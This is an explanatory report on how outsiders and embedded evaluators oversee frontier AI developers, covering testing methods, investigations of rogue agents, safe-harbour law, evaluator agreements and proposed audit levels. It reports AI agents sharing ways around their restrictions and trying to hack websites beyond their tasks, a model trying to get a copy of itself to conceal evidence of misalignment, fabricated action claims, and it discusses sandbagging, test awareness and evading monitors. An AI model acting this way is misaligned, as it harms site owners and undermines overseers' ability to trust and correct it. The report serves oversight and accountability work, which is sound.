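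Transluce's shortcut is the propensity bound, or PRBO. A person describes the behaviour in plain language, and a judge model scores replies against the description from 0 to 1. Another model, the investigator, then searches for prompts that draw the behaviour out and proposes replies that show it. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* gives the score that the investigator tries to raise:

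PRBO = average of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ·J(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt and y is a reply. The tested model would write that reply with probability p(y|x), and the investigator proposes it with probability q(y|x). J is the judge's score, and λ sets its weight. The investigator therefore gains from proposing replies that show the behaviour, but loses if the tested model would almost never write them.

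The score gives a minimum because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. If every reply the investigator proposes for a prompt shows the behaviour, the tested model's true rate on that prompt is at least the average of p/q. So if log p − log q averages −9.2, the true rate is at least e^−9.2, or about 1 in 10,000. Better proposals can raise this minimum but, apart from sampling error, can't raise it above the true rate. When the judge gives partial scores, the same inequality gives a minimum for the logarithm of the average of e^(λJ), which combines how often the model shows the behaviour with how strongly.

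A good search should move towards prompts that real people might send. Transluce illustrates this with an invented example, a search for prompts that make a model spontaneously switch out of English. The investigator first asks for a reply half in Spanish, which the judge scores at only 0.09 because a switch on request isn't spontaneous. The investigator then quotes a grandmother's Spanish saying about food and asks what it means. The score rises to 0.44, and the proposed replies also become much more likely under the tested model. Wider variations bring the score to 0.66.

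In tests, the investigators worked on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. *Transluce*, a profile of the nonprofit by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, reports that they found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, a behaviour nobody had known about.

The calculation needs p(y|x) for text the investigator chose. Investigators can compute this with open weights but not through a normal chat window. On a closed model, outsiders can still send automatically generated prompts and count the bad replies. Transluce says small specialised models found ways past the safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every frontier system it tested. This is a serious finding about the safeguards, but it doesn't establish a minimum rate.

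Even a perfect minimum for one prompt doesn't show how often people send prompts like it. Developers can check their users' conversations, but outsiders have to imitate the users, and their estimate of the rate will be wrong if the imitation is inaccurate. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes work on realistic user simulators for this purpose.

### Training one model to answer questions about another

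Each of these methods needs a person to set up the investigation. In July 2026, Transluce published a plan for what it calls a foundation model for oversight, an AI system that would learn from a huge number of experiments on another model and then answer questions about that model. If a user asked when the model sandbags (deliberately does worse on a test), the system would reply with an experiment the user could run.

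The plan turns that question into a short computer program. It takes a description of a type of task, such as "moderately difficult coding problems", and has a language model write 20 tasks that fit. The model under test attempts each task twice, once with "SAFETY EVAL" at the top and once without. A judge rates the skill of each answer out of 10. The program prints whether the unlabelled answers scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, followed by the original description.

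That order matters because a language model trained to continue many such printouts would have to predict, after "True", which type of task had produced the gap, so it would learn to infer a result's cause. A user who asked about sandbagging would get a likely type of task and could run the program to check whether the gap appeared.

Transluce wants about 100,000 programs, adapted by AI from published experiments, with about 10,000 sets of inputs for each, for a total of a billion examples, or roughly a trillion tokens. It plans to start with about 10,000 examples of a single task and a model of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and to grow only if the results improve as predicted. Transluce hopes that at 10 million examples and about 100 billion parameters, the system will beat its earlier, specially trained versions without any extra training for the task.

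Transluce argues that the training data can never be wrong, because every answer comes from running a program. Running the program ensures that the printed result is correct, but not that the program matches the question. A model that recognises tests by subtler signs could ignore the "SAFETY EVAL" label and still sandbag elsewhere, and the judge could assess skill incorrectly. Transluce intends to have people rate whether the programs match the questions. This would help with obvious mismatches, but a cheat sophisticated enough to fool an expert would be harder to catch.

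Transluce has already built smaller systems of this type. Its Predictive Concept Decoders turn a model's internal states into short lists of concepts and use them to answer questions about its behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown, they can reveal information that a model hides, such as a secret hint. But the decoders need access to the model's activations, and many of the experiments in the larger plan also alter activations or retrain the model. An outsider studying a closed model could run only the experiments that involve sending prompts and reading replies.

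### Following agents across the public internet

The strongest evidence for uninvited investigation came on 4 September 2026, when collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presented about 18,000 posts by agents that had got loose on an old German-language wiki. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had been looking up facts on the web and were using the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Nine days earlier, OpenAI and METR had published reports on a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, but neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. The investigators think the two incidents were separate, so the omission may have been innocent. Even so, the public learned about the wiki from people who had not asked for OpenAI's permission to investigate.

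Transluce and its collaborators then searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web links and publishes a report on each. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from agents using the service to get around limits on their web access. This activity went back to at least 6 March. In three cases, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to break into the website that held it, although their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. On the day of publication, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

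*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) followed a week later, with evidence from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude attempt to make its database ignore its filters. The requests matched a question in a public Google benchmark about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to students who reported racial harassment. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai", and 99.6% of those used the settings needed for that question. The agents had probably been trying to answer a research question, and the department said it saw no effect on its services. Cable and colleagues found no case in these datasets of agents obtaining non-public information.

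Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also collects shorter posts by volunteers. The investigators' confidence about who was responsible varies considerably between cases.

| Incident in 2026 | What investigators found | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico library, 25–26 May | Failed hacking attempt | No direct link to the OpenAI agents |
| Data USA, 28 May | Failed hacking attempt | Linked to agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
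| Australian health statistics agency, 20–21 June | Failed hacking attempt | Linked to the same OpenAI agents |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | Over 200,000 requests; failed hacking attempt | Some requests tagged "oai" |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | 899 requests, 13 of them attacks | Not confidently attributed to OpenAI |
| Exam question about a jazz recording, posted 4 October | Code spread over 42 web addresses | Model and operator unknown |
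| Historical newspaper searches, posted 14 October | Searches across five archives | Model and operator unknown |
| Public benchmark runs, posted 14 October | Attempts to bypass website checks; no success established | MiniMax, GLM and Grok models |

Investigators linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI by matching targets, methods and dates with agents the company had already acknowledged. A name or tag is weaker evidence. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced a group of agents to the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Some agents called themselves Claude, but the investigators think that name was probably wrong. Even a correct model name wouldn't identify the operator, since anyone can run an open-weight model and many businesses rent closed ones.

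### The legal position of uninvited testers

Outside investigators can read public records of agents' activity without accepting the developer's terms of use, but they have to accept those terms to test a chatbot through an account, so such testing isn't entirely free of a contract. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, has warned that leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, including attempts to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Researchers who went ahead risked a ban or a lawsuit. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* also describes researchers' fear that breaking the rules could keep them from getting a job at one of these companies later.

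Outside testers in the United States face somewhat less risk of criminal prosecution than they once did. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as CyberScoop reported. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and much AI testing isn't obviously security research. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly protect tests for bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs. A tester who shows that a chatbot gives different advice to Black and white patients may have less legal protection than one who finds a software bug, even though the finding may be more important.

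Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year after that pledge, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept it.

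The proposal now exists as a standard text. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. It extends a 2022 version for ordinary software, which Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes as widely adopted. An organisation that adopts a safe harbour authorises good-faith research and promises not to take legal action over it. As HackerOne defines the term, only that organisation makes the promise, so a tester still has no protection from a developer that hasn't adopted one.

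Transluce's August policy allows it to publish findings without first warning the developer if the developer offers no reasonable safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against testers. This gives companies a small reason to adopt a safe harbour if they want to learn about flaws before their customers do.

### Limits of the view from outside

Public traces show what an agent did, but often not why. The collusion.wiki investigators could read what the agents had posted, but not their chains of thought, which only OpenAI held. The investigators couldn't establish whether the agents were in training or taking a test. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the same wave of activity using public data. Some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, and they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. Cable and colleagues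 likewise couldn't rule out successful attacks through private scans. A finding of "no evidence of a break-in" from outside investigators is therefore weaker than the same finding from someone with the company's own logs.

Outsiders can also find only the mistakes that agents make in public. The September investigations revealed agents that appear to have been internal to OpenAI, but only because those agents had interacted with public websites. If a developer seals its test environment properly, outsiders will find nothing, even if its models still try to get out.

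An uninvited tester can't examine a new model or its safeguards before release. Transluce's best-known early result, published in April 2025, relied on access to an unreleased model. It found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 persistently claimed to have taken actions that it had made up. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, and the finding is now mainly of historical interest. Even when it was published, it applied to a version that the public never used.

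Outside investigators also can't see how the agents were trained. Cable and colleagues noticed that agents seemed to become more resourceful between November 2025 and June 2026, moving from simple lookups to attempted break-ins. This is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but doesn't prove it. If training rewarded agents for getting the data by any means, blocking a few websites won't solve the problem. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need OpenAI's training records.

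## The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator working inside OpenAI could ask to see those training records. Supporters of embedding, in which an outside organisation's staff work in a developer's offices and on its systems, think the most serious risks arise while a company is training a model and using it in-house. Most of what a model does during that time leaves no public traces like those the agents left on the German wiki.

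### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access only to a model's final checkpoint (the version about to be released), and only shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, lists what such testing misses.

A company often uses a new model internally long before releasing it. During that time a misaligned model, one with goals its makers didn't intend, might run copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent either. The danger depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who can only chat with the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs, or what staff do when a monitor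 raises an alarm. Apollo's last point is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass.

Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a stronger argument against final-checkpoint testing than for embedding evaluators. OpenAI's own staff had all the access an embedded evaluator could want, and the attack still happened. To prevent it, an embedded evaluator would have had to notice a problem the staff missed or persuade them to act on one.

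METR's reasoning starts from its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran under the older arrangement before the model's release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a risk questionnaire. It also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour.

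If a later model misbehaves much less than its predecessor, training may have improved its behaviour, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. A test of the finished model could give the same clean result in both cases. METR concluded that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator with the training history could check, for example, whether the misbehaviour faded gradually or, more worryingly, stopped soon after staff began penalising whatever the monitors had flagged.

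METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations that a developer could carry out with METR. All three depend on records that only the developer has. The first covers the company's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second covers whether the company's own agents could get away with causing serious harm, and the third measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

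METR had already tried short visits. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, in work published in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The same day, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the essay's most concrete promise.

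Amodei proposed that each frontier company give ongoing, "employee-like" access to a team of embedded evaluators, for example from METR. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access without waiting for anyone else. The critic SE Gyges quotes the pledge in full before rejecting it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026).

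Amodei also called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A company could publicly delay its releases while still training at full speed, which outsiders mostly can't see. Another reason is that Anthropic decides what goes into its own safety reports. Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that, although these reports already run to hundreds of pages, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

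Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge that day. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in favour of embedding outside organisations.

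According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a looser promise, to work with auditors or evaluators from outside the company. A company could probably keep that promise without letting an evaluator into the building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that when OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

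### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators chaired by Transluce, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It began with more than 100 signatories, and later had over 200 according to Transluce's *Governance* page. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who all signed in a personal capacity. The heads of Transluce, EleutherAI and AVERI also signed, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Some signatories therefore work for organisations that stood to gain the access they were asking for, but such people also know best what an evaluator needs.

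The signatories want every frontier company to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them and have no other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise. It lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its employees.
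3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact for a limited time only, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they have funding that a critical report can't end.
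5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

In the last condition, the signatories define "employee-like access" by comparison with senior risk staff. A new sales recruit and the head of a safety team can open very different files, so naming a specific group makes it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise.

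The third condition gives the companies more discretion because "intellectual property" could cover nearly everything a developer knows about training a model. The time limit may therefore protect readers better than the list of permitted reasons does. The signatories describe embedding evaluators as a complement to public transparency and to wider access for other researchers.

### The developers' reasons for limits

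Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing all its safety evidence. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to embed evaluators who can see the confidential material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Under this arrangement, confidentiality also places some limits on what they publish.

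METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a further reason. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". This worry is plausible, because evidence that a certain way of using AI has doubled the speed of research also shows rivals what to copy. A company that wants the whole field to slow down has a safety reason to keep such evidence private, but it also has a commercial one, and readers of the published assessment can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

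OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements so that it can share confidential information with them. By default, it offered them models and information that were intended for the public or ready for release. It would share more, under strict security, if an important safety question required it. It also reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

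The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with that post had broad confidentiality terms. One excerpt treated the outputs of unreleased models, and any work an evaluator had produced using them, as confidential. The definition of confidential information also covered the terms of the agreement itself.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and their review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR still considers it very reasonable for a company to check a report for accidental leaks, and it sees value in developers being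 able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence.

Security is also a fair concern, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

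These reasons support some limits better than others. The risk of theft is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops in a company office, and protecting trade secrets is a good reason to remove a figure for computing power from a report. Neither is much of a reason to stop an evaluator from publishing a general conclusion or hearing an employee's worries in private.

### Five agreements compared

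Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team of six had received company equipment and a workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) added that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The Evaluator Forum's letter makes a similar comparison. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

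OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. A dash in the table means the term is unconfirmed.

| Evaluator | Staff | Duration | Scope | Models and records opened | Payment | Who approves staff | Redaction right | Dispute route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing, under the pledge | Risk assessments | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's risk team | None | — | Non-public information; no veto on publishing | — |
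| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | — | — | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — |
| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a monitoring assessment planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None | — | Confidential information | — |
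| Transluce at OpenAI | — | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | — | — | Confidential information | — |

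METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. This is true and important, but a company without a veto can still have the right to redact any non-public information, as Anthropic had in METR's November assessment. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing that it considers a risk serious, but it can remove the evidence others would need to judge whether METR is right. METR may disclose that Anthropic used this right, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed.

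METR's first assignment at OpenAI is narrower. It covers only the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Within the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and could look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

Goodfire's agreement is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Interpretability work on live training runs could be very useful to OpenAI, but Goodfire's agreement probably doesn't count as an independent check, which would mean OpenAI has accepted three such checks rather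 than four.

OpenAI's announcement also includes common protocols for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote on X that the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models used by OpenAI's researchers. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

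### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December. That includes Christmas and New Year, so the working time may be less than six weeks.

The evaluators will study OpenAI's internal tests of alignment after post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model already trained on a large body of text. They will mainly examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend. If OpenAI measures a deception rate of 1%, for instance, Transluce might read the transcripts behind the figure and look for lies the test missed. It can also run some of its own tests on the available models. Since it sees only selected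 tests, it will be less able to judge whether the others are equally good.

Transluce has access to models that include at least one OpenAI uses only internally, and it can read raw chains of thought. It can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

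Transluce chose not to take money from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits paid evaluations if both sides disclose them, though Transluce had carried out none by 3 November. The policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but the company being assessed is applying them to its own assessors.

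The most important term is that Transluce may examine internal-only models but can publish results only about released ones. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch deception reliably in a released model but miss much of it in an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first result, which might reassure readers. It is unclear whether Transluce could publish the second if OpenAI later released the internal model. The restriction also fits badly with the main argument for embedding, because Apollo and METR want evaluators inside companies to examine models that the public can't use yet.

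An unredacted copy of the findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. This partly makes up for the restriction, since people with authority over the company can read what the public can't. It also nearly meets the Evaluator Forum's condition on access to boards, though the committee decides whether to act on the findings. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

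Transluce has editorial control over everything else in its report and can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions. It plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. It says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

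### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. They will assess four claims by OpenAI: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

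Much of what an evaluator learns inside a company comes from conversations, and Apollo can't freely publish what it learns that way. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a team dropped a planned safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can confirm it independently, perhaps from a planning document. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

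There is a reasonable case for this rule, since the engineer might be mistaken or might be describing a test that another team ran a week later, and a published report shouldn't rely on hearsay. But the rule makes it hardest to publish information that nobody wrote down, which an evaluator has to be inside the company to hear.

Under a second rule, NPR reports, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to keep a complaint from the company. It also falls short of the candid one-on-one conversations in the Evaluator Forum's letter. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations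 seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

In return, Apollo obtained what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which it considers essential to the pilot. It can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. This is an improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts, in which the terms themselves were confidential. It also gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, since each refused attestation adds a sentence to Apollo's report and a dozen of them would be embarrassing.

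## The case for auditing as a profession with graded standards

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated each of these agreements separately, so anyone deciding how far to trust an evaluator's report has to study the contract behind it. AVERI, a think tank cofounded by Miles Brundage, wants auditors to follow common rules and to state in each report how much confidence the report deserves. Fortune (2026) described the idea behind AVERI's launch as not letting AI companies evaluate themselves.

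### Why publishing more isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues think companies could and should publish more, but they don't expect this to settle whether a company is safe. Like Anthropic, they consider some of the evidence too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and they say much of it takes an expert to interpret. Publicly traded companies handle a similar problem by having a qualified outsider examine their confidential accounts and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

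They also expect tests of public products to become less informative. Companies may offer their most dangerous models only to selected customers and say less about their safeguards as criminals and governments misuse AI.

Under this plan the public still can't see the evidence and has to trust the auditor, so the proposal includes professional rules. Auditors would choose their own methods, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

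The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model could still miss dangers elsewhere. The company's public chatbot may behave well while an internal research model with wider permissions does not. A new tool or a looser filter can make last month's result out of date. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe once an agent combines them, and a company with a well-guarded public service may leave its weights where a thief could copy them.

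### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access from the levels below it. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Confidence in the conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; chain of thought and output-word scores; safety filters on or off | Written statements; organisation chart; attestations about training | Some: no glaring problems found, but the auditors rely heavily on the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
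| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; all safeguards removable | Safety documents; decision and incident records; some training data; staff interviews | Moderate: mostly direct evidence, which can expose negligence and cherry-picking but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; detailed computing records; continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant person; internal messages about safety and security | High: the conclusion is very likely true, barring sophisticated deception or weaknesses unknown to the whole industry | Several million dollars a year |
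| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspection of weights, data and deployment settings | Several independent teams with full access; short-notice inspections | Very high: the conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company is determined to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest that a leading developer could be defined as a company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

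They rate the best practice as of December 2025 at AAL-1, and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators rely on public access, which is less than AAL-1 requires. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. If large investments were made soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The embedding agreements of autumn 2026 don't exactly match the levels in the table. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1, while METR's continuing access at Anthropic provides much of what AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and in September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* was still proposing a body to accredit them.

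### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its new coding model does not sabotage its users' work, meaning that the model never deliberately plants a flaw or secretly does a worse job than it could.

AAL-1 auditors might have four weeks to test a model on 2,000 programming tasks. Some tasks include a motive for sabotage, such as a memo revealing that the finished software will replace the model. The auditors look for planted flaws in the code and for plotting in the chain of thought. If they find no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that the true rate on tasks like these is below about 0.15%. A service that handles a million such tasks a day could still produce up to about 1,500 acts of sabotage daily. The auditors also have to assume that the model didn't recognise the test and that the company described its training accurately. They could report that they found no sabotage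 in four weeks of testing.

With several months and AAL-2 access, the auditors can check the developer's own evidence. They rerun a sample of its sabotage tests, read records of incidents during internal use and interview the engineers who dealt with them. They compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. They look for sandbagging using whatever internal signals the contract lets them see. The auditors could now report that the developer described its tests accurately and followed its release rules. They could still miss sabotage by an internal model outside their sample.

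At AAL-3, the auditors' claim can cover every model the company has. They stay for years, watch training runs as they happen and can read all the weights and training data. If a model leaves a suspicious bug in a customer's code, they can search its training for anything that might have rewarded that. Their certificate lapses automatically when the company makes a material change. They could still be wrong if the company has compromised the monitoring, or if the best available alignment methods share an undiscovered flaw.

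AAL-4 auditors assume the company may be lying to them. They test chips for tampering, look for computing power the company can't account for, arrive unannounced and pay rewards to whistleblowers. They could then report that the company isn't secretly running a version of its model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a US-China agreement on baseline safety standards.

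Moving from AAL-3 to AAL-4 gives much more protection against a dishonest company but little more against a dishonest model. Auditors can use secure logs to check which weights ran on which chips, but not to learn what those weights will do in a situation that no test has covered.

### Lessons from industries that already have auditors

Financial auditing is the closest precedent. Accountants review confidential records, apply standard measures and distinguish mistakes from fraud. But Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments firm, collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues take these cases as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers to audit.

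The proposed standards would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would need varied sources of income. At AAL-3, their funding would have to come from someone other than the company being audited.

Financial auditors also face an "expectations gap". The public often thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditors have promised much less. The assurance levels are partly meant to prevent this by specifying what the auditors could have missed at each level. But a hospital manager who sees "AAL-1" in a brochure may still not realise that the auditors had three weeks and accepted the company's account of its training without checking it.

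Aviation has several layers of protection, including design approval, mandatory incident reports and, in some cases, criminal liability. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. AI auditors can learn something different from penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems. These testers look for weaknesses nobody thought to put on a checklist, then help the company fix them.

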